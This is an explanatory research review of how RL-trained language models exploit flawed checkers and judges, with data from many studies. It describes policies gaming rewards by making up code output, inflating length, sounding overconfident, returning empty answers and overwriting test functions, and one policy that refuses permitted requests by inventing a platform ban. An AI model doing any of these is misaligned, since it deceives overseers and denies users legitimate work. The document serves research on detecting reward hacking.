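- **The direction of the error matters.** In experiments by Rad and colleagues with a J of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with a perfect checker.

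### Training with errors that a policy can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They then added one specific error at a time to this perfect checker, trained for up to 500 steps, and measured how many new sums the model got right:

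| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
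| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model scored 3.4 points lower when the reward accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" lowered its score by 85 points, leaving it far below its score before training, when it got about 20% of the sums right.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned to write different things along with them. With "Certainly", the model began with the word and then usually did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output. An invented number earned just as high a reward, so training reinforced the habit and the model stopped doing arithmetic.

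Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. A positive number means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of answers before training and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. Accuracy levelled off at about 68%. The phrase "reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and accuracy fell to 2% because the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but was rarer, at 5.9%. The model stopped using it during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

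Error rates at the start of training predicted these outcomes poorly. In one run, the checker rejected every answer in English, so it wrongly rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. In another run, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, instead of both. This lowered the initial error rate, but final accuracy was worse.

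Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error did it no harm. But the same model made no progress when the checker allowed a relative error of 0.0001, the tolerance that Xin found in a real checker. How reliably the trigger earns a reward also matters. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, since a correct answer earned more reward.

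The researchers also tried using the perfect checker for some steps. Using it on one step in ten largely repaired the milder failures, such as the one with "Certainly", but with "python", accuracy still collapsed, only a little more slowly. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with a correct answer. This is evidence for including a reliable reward, but not direct evidence for putting it first, because the experiment alternated the two checkers throughout.

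The main limitation is that the researchers planted these errors. Errors in real test suites can be much less harmful. In a run on MBPP described by Gupta and Joshi, faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on new problems. False positives did not increase over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no easy way to produce more of them. But the logic task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, where the checker was also a fixed program, shows that a developer can't assume this in advance.

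Real judges have produced the more harmful pattern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced the unit tests of MBPP with a language model that reads a program and predicts whether it would pass them. The best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell. Each result comes from a single run.

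### Agreement with a stronger judge

Open-ended tasks often have no true score, so developers measure a judge by how often it agrees with a stronger one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues tested whether this measure identifies the best judge for training. They screened 52 models as rubric judges and chose 12 for further experiments on medical, legal and financial questions. They used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as the reference for both measuring agreement and scoring the trained policies.

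Higher agreement did not reliably lead to a better policy. The measure of agreement was F1, which combines false positives and false negatives and is 1 when the two judges always agree. On medical questions, OpenAI's GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than xAI's Grok 4.20, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. On the harder medical questions, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma gave one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before. That policy had started as a copy of Qwen3 8B.

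Two features of the training help explain the mismatch. The reward gives some criteria more weight than others, while F1 counts them all equally. GRPO also compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly credits all eight answers with the same criterion, its agreement falls but the order of the answers doesn't change. A judge that makes fewer mistakes, but only on some of the answers, can do more damage because it can change their order.

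Agreement is still useful for ruling out very weak judges. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 on the harder medical questions and produced poor policies, including a 1.7-billion-parameter one that ended well below its starting score. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for judges that have a reference answer, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it. The ranking of judges between these extremes is unclear. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat their runs in a controlled way, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

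This is a problem for the premise because agreement with a better judge is the most natural way to define how reliable a judge-based reward is. If that measure cannot rank a dozen judges on the same task, it is unlikely to show whether a judge on one task is more reliable than a test suite on another.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot find a checker's exploitable errors by watching training without extra information. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The average reward is then the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are hacks. If the average reward rises from 40% to 60% while hacks grow from a tenth of the accepted answers to half of them, the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 30%, even though the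 reward curve shows only an improvement.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are hacks. The checker returns the same results in both, so the policy gets the same updates and the complete record of training is the same. A monitoring program that uses only this record therefore can't tell the two worlds apart, and can't guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

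Hacks can also lead to more hacks, because the larger their share of accepted answers, the more they contribute to the next update. Moya and colleagues show that other effects of the update can offset this, so hacks don't necessarily become more common.

One proposed remedy is to independently check whether some of the accepted answers are correct, then use the results to correct the training. In a language-model experiment, correctness fell while the reward rose, and this correction reversed the decline.

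### What a reliability ranking should measure

A defensible ranking would therefore start from audited samples of the policy's own answers, not from the reward's label or a judge benchmark. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, at the start and end of training, because judges can lose accuracy as the policy gets stronger. They also recommend testing model-based verifiers with adversarial attacks and tracking an independent measure of correctness alongside the training reward.

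False positives should count more than false negatives, and exploitable false positives should count most. A developer can use a few thousand answers to estimate how common a suspected trigger is and whether it tends to appear in good or bad work. This isn't possible for triggers nobody has thought of, so short trial runs with audits would still be necessary. It would also help to check whether the reward ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, because GRPO compares those answers with each other.

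By these standards, matching mathematics answers against a good key belongs near the top. It rejects many correct answers but rarely rewards wrong ones. Test suites, constraint checkers and judges need to be assessed individually. Chang and colleagues' ranking, which considers how easily the policy can game each reward in practice, fits the evidence better than a simple division into verifiable and judge-based rewards.

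Such a ranking describes how reliable each reward is for a particular policy, and each stage changes the policy. A judge that is safe to use with the initial model may be exploitable after a coding stage has taught the model to write "python" in every answer. The developer therefore could not fix the whole order from measurements of the initial model, and would have to measure the later rewards again when the policy reaches them.

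## How training exploits a judge through length, style and empty answers

A judge's mistakes matter for the order of stages only if training teaches the policy to trigger them. DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen this happen. The checker that accepted any answer containing "python" shows how severe the problem can be, but researchers planted that error. Ordinary judges and reward models have unplanted errors, and researchers have tracked several of them during training.

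### Longer answers

The best-known error is a bias towards length, which starts in the preference data. When people compare two answers, they tend to choose the longer one, often because it contains more useful detail. A reward model trained on these choices learns to associate length with approval, so it gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing.

GRPO can turn a reward model's bias toward length into longer answers. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt, four with 250 tokens and four with 350, and the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens. Although the scores differ by only 0.1, the longer answers have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. The update makes longer answers more likely, so the typical answer is longer in the next round, and answers that exceed this new length get the positive advantage. The reward keeps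 rising, and only a KL penalty or a cap on tokens limits the growth. Real answers also differ in quality, so length is usually only part of the advantage.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts. Judges used for evaluation can also favor longer answers, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, therefore added a length-controlled version in 2024. Controlling for length raised its agreement with the Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF were among those whose scores depended most on length.

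Current models still show the effect. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with a widely used open reward model and measured the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model as judge:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
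| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled answer length. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, so whether it improved depends on the benchmark.

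The rescaled reward is their remedy. It multiplies the reward of each answer by

1 / (1 + α × length of the answer / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%, so the longer answer needs a score about 25% higher to earn more. A more common remedy subtracts a penalty that grows with length, but the policy can then raise its reward by writing very short answers, however bad they are. With multiplication, a worthless answer earns almost nothing at any length. Subtracting a penalty reduced task performance at every strength tested.

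These results also show that the models learned to do more than write longer answers. With the rescaled reward, the 8-billion-parameter model gained nearly 16 points on Arena-Hard while its answers stayed about as long as before.

Answers can also grow longer without a judge. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verified answers, its solutions on MATH-500 grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Longer answers alone are therefore not evidence that a policy is exploiting a judge.

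Developers can also correct the reward model itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several reward models trained to be less sensitive to length, and reports that reducing the bias did not harm the policy's reasoning or knowledge. More simply, developers can pair answers of similar length in the preference data. Length then can't predict which answer people chose, so the reward model can't learn the bias from those pairs, though it could still learn to favour some other feature of style.

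### Small and large reward models

How much a reward model responds to style depends partly on its size. Researchers at Nvidia trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs. The smaller models tended to respond more to an answer's style than to its overall quality. This made only a modest difference on RewardBench, where the smallest model scored 92.0 and the largest 95.2. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

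The difference between the reward models mattered more in training. The researchers used reward models of different sizes to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLHF. They scored the results on Arena-Hard with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The largest reward model gave the best style-controlled score. With the smallest, the score dropped substantially after controlling for style, and the training curves showed the policy earning more reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with the largest reward model, which also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME. Coding results differed by less than 1%.

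Training with the smallest reward model also tended to collapse. The team delayed this by changing how it averaged the loss and by limiting rewards to the range −1 to 1, which moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 950. Limiting rewards raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. These differences are small, but they suggest that some of the extra training improved style rather than substance.

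A larger reward model is therefore useful, though it takes a lot of compute when it is ten times the size of the policy. It also has limits, since the Nvidia team found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could make RLHF unstable, and that leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered AIME results by 2%. Style control combines several features, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from formatting and how much from length.

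### Confident tone and flattery

Suppressing one bias can bring out another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The experiment compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems.

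A plausible explanation is that the policy can gain reward by dropping hedges and sounding certain. If a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was" takes ten tokens, it lowers the reward by 0.8 points at λ = 8. On the usual scale for reward models, a gap of 0.8 points between two answers means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 69% of the time.

Without the length penalty, RLHF left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so it did not cause the overconfidence by itself. The researchers also measured flattery as how often the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and found that the penalty had no significant effect on it. They had some reason to expect an effect, because in a separate sample of 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter.

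Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the test includes the true reward. The outcome depends on what a policy writes after training with the corrected model, which the fixed answers don't determine.

Across all the prompts in AlpacaEval, one published method for correcting length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of them the link between length and score was stronger than before. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so this is the bias that would affect training. None of 30 published correction methods came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The researchers recommend trying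 each correction on at least two policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

Researchers can also add a known bias to a judge to study how policies find it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with rubric judges, including one that favours self-praise. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight added biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases less closely tied to the task. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model trained with a judge that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so a large part of the gain had come from wording.

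### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. This model scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Ordinary judges learned to give a score directly, while reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the reference judge scored the resulting policies' answers to separate prompts.

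By the end of training, ordinary judges gave most of the policies trained with them the maximum score of 9, while the reference judge's score rose for a time and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger ones delayed the decline and led to a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline at any of the four strengths tested. Rubrics that the reference judge wrote raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but policies exploited that judge too.

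Reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter one had an agreement of only 85.9, lower than the ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge's. Yet the scores that the reference judge gave to policies trained with it kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The researchers then read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained in this way. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and said platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned what the user had requested. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. More than 100 answers the researchers inspected used the same strategy. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help.

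The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5. On the harder general prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This second policy invented extra requirements and met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which put the other answer at a disadvantage.

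This did not happen in every experiment. Policies trained from two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the reference judge's reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge used in training. Perhaps a judge that closely imitates the reference judge shares its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool the other.

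A higher score from an independent judge is therefore weak evidence that a judged stage has improved a model, unless someone also reads the answers. Rubrics have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a stronger judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

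### Empty answers

While the policies that fooled these judges wrote elaborate answers, others have collapsed into answers with almost no content. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a judge that accepts stock opening phrases, in which 94.26% of the policy's answers became "Thought Process:". Ten runs on competition mathematics used a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts and differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers, and the other five did not collapse.

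Developers can train a judge to reject the strings that fool it. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of these false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. So a judge can have many flaws, and a developer needs to know which ones a policy is likely to find.

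### Which flaw the policy finds first

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's rate of accepting it

This is the expected number of rewarded uses of the pattern in each step. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them, it merely claims that its "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepts 61% of these claims. In another 1%, it says that unnamed theorems prove the answer, and the judge accepts 90%. The exposures are

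256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1

256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3

Based on exposure, we would expect the claim about algorithms to spread first, because it earns the policy a reward more often than the claim about theorems does. If we tested only the judge, the claim about theorems would look more dangerous.

In one experiment, a short round of supervised fine-tuning included the two claims in 2% and 1% of the examples, and the policy then produced them about 2.1% and 0.5% of the time. In both runs, the policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, at step 50 or 60.

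The main experiment used 14 such patterns, including a single "{", the words "Thought process:" and fake system messages. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. A hidden rule-based checker recorded whether the policy's answers were correct. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

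Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers naturally contained one of these patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore put each pattern into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples and rotated the amounts between runs. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

They did 36 main runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12:

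| Measure | Runs in which it identified the first exploited pattern | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. In these runs, the acceptance rate alone separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones quite well, but exposure is clearly better at identifying which pattern comes first.

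Overall accuracy was a misleading predictor of which judge the policy would exploit. A verifier fine-tuned from a small DeepSeek model classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original on only 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

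Exposure also helped to predict when exploitation would begin. In the 12 runs, the policy had typically collected a few hundred rewards for a pattern by the time it began exploiting it, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. For exposures of 3.1 and 2.3, the fitted formula predicts that exploitation will begin at steps 87 and 119. In six later runs with only two patterns each, the policy always exploited the predicted pattern first, but 27% to 38% earlier than the formula's central estimate.

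The measure is less useful after that, because the first pattern changes the groups in which GRPO compares answers. If the claim about algorithms has taken over and the judge accepts 61% of the answers in a typical group, a claim about theorems with a 90% acceptance rate scores above the group's average. It can then spread if the policy still produces it. In three of four runs with such pairs, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced the first one by step 300.

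Lyu and colleagues also tested blocking a single pattern. In two runs, they automatically rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy found another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs with any pattern blocked.

Policies never exploited many of the judges' flaws. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. One specialized verifier, xVerify, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but accepted almost no other pattern. When only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contained that symbol, the policy did not exploit it, as predicted.

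The planted patterns are also the study's main limitation. They made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though only 3% to 3.8% in the later runs with two patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of one small policy. A larger policy might discover patterns that the researchers did not list, and a developer can't calculate the exposure of an unknown pattern.

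### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, no pattern spread, even at an exposure of 9.4. The researchers trained 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, and in seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems.

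GRPO helps explain the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The mean reward is q, so an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it, and dividing by the standard deviation gives this formula. (The 7 appears because the training software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the earlier examples.)

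On a hard problem, a fake answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so q is 1/8 and the fake answer's advantage is 2.47. On an easy problem, the judge might accept five correct answers along with the fake one, so q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. The same fake answer therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement on the hard problem. In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, a fake answer gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one.

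Rejections matter too. When the judge rejects a fake answer on an easy problem, most of the other answers in the group have earned a reward, so the fake one gets a large negative advantage. The average effect on a pattern is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where a is the judge's rate of accepting the pattern. For the claim about algorithms, a is 0.61. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers to hard problems, the result is +0.98. If it accepts 64% of answers to easy problems, the result is −0.06, so training gradually discourages the claim even though the judge usually accepts it. When Lyu and colleagues included this effect in their measure, the chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one rose from 97.4% to 99.3%.

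The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. But a policy that can earn most of the reward by doing the task well gains less from fooling the judge, which supports Chang and colleagues' reason for placing their partly judged instruction-following stage early. The risk of a judged stage therefore depends on the prompts and what the policy can already do, as well as the judge.

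## The argument for training on the most reliable reward first

A policy that can already earn reward honestly gains less from fooling a judge, so a developer might make a judged stage safer by putting a verified stage before it. Spelled out in full, the argument for Chang and colleagues' order has five premises:

1. Rewards differ in how reliably they track the quality the developer wants.
2. Training exploits the unreliable ones.
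3. Most training should therefore use reliable rewards, and only a little should use the rest.
4. A verified stage makes a later judged stage safer.
5. The gains from the verified stage survive the judged stage.

The measured error rates support premise 1, although the more reliable rewards are not always the verifiable ones. The experiments on length, style and empty answers support premise 2 for many judges but not all. Premise 5 depends on how much a model forgets between stages. The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

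### How much judged training is too much

Premise 3 assumes that a little training on an unreliable reward helps and that a lot does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The true reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

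One formula fitted these curves well:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and the true reward is 0 at the start. The constant a reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

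The slope of the curve is a − b × log d − b. It reaches zero, and the true reward its peak, at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

The whole gain is gone when a = b × log d, which means d = exp(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL of about 20:

| KL from the starting model | d | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
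| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

The first 4 units of KL produce 81% of the maximum gain, and the next 16 produce the rest. Whatever the values of a and b, the gain falls to zero when KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. In the PPO runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 300 would lose its entire gain by about step 815.

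The peak also depends heavily on the reward model. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises the largest gain from 1.79 to 3.09. The amount of judged training that counts as "only a little" can therefore differ greatly between two judges that look fairly similar.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the formula on methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula. The evidence that performance rises and then falls with optimization is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

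Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when the reward model has learned from a given amount of data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and K is the KL that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. A hundredfold increase in the data adds log 100 = 4.6 to log M, so it justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL.

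To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the results. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The researchers chose the best of up to 8,192 answers or gave more weight to high-scoring answers, but they did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than choosing the best answer does, so a developer can't take a KL limit for a judged stage directly from Aouad and colleagues' experiment.

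These studies give good reasons to keep training on judge-based rewards short. They don't show that the remaining steps should go to verifiable rewards, because that depends on what the model can still learn from verifiable tasks and whether users need it.

The law also doesn't determine the order. Suppose a judged stage moves the policy by a KL of 20 from the stage's starting model. As long as a and b are the same, the formula gives the same gain and risk whether the verified stage comes before or after. To derive an order from the law, we would need to show that a verified stage improves a or b, which is a version of premise 4.

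A verified stage could also change the model's answers for the worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If a developer collects preferences on the original model's answers and then runs a long verified stage, the policy's answers may already differ from that data when the judged stage begins. The developer could avoid this by collecting new preferences on the model's answers after the verified stage, at extra cost.

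### How a verified stage could protect the judged one

Premise 4 has two plausible mechanisms. One is the KL penalty. If the judged stage uses the verified model as its reference, the penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that can already solve problems. With unlimited training, the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability × exp(reward / β)

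Suppose the judge gives a certain fake answer 1 point more than an honest one. The table shows how often the final policy would write the fake answer, depending on how common it was in the reference model:

| Penalty strength | Fake answer in 10% of the reference model's output | Fake answer in 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

With the stronger penalty, the fake answer stays rare if the verified stage has made it rare. With the weaker one, the judge's error makes the fake answer common from either starting point. Real training stops well before this limit, but the calculation shows that the mechanism requires the verified stage to make the fake answer rare on the kind of prompt the judge will score. It also requires a large β, but several recent recipes set β to zero.

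Experiments with KL penalties are not encouraging either. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty also failed to prevent the decline in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The other mechanism is competence. A model that is better at a task can more easily earn reward without cheating. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied this with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming exercises from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

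Training went through three phases. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but earned little reward, because their own programs failed some of the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the exercises but seldom succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time when it could and solved 1.2% of the exercises when it couldn't.

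Wu and Tang then changed how much honest reward was available. On easier exercises, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made both models return to cheating sooner. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of easy and hard exercises, because the limit changes the amount of honest reward without changing the exercises. The result also agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited a judge only on hard problems.

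This result is still far from establishing premise 4, because the faulty reward came from a test suite with careless permissions rather than a judge, and the honest reward came from the same task in the same stage. A verified stage in mathematics would help only if it made the policy better at what the judge later scores. That is likely if the judge scores scientific explanations, but much less likely if it scores short stories.

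Skill can also make cheating more effective. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing result looks like from their honest attempts in the middle phase, and that this helped them find the rewrite that worked.

### Stronger policies make less obvious mistakes

A verified stage may also make judging harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge all the solutions without seeing the right answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly all the judges, and on problems testing general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

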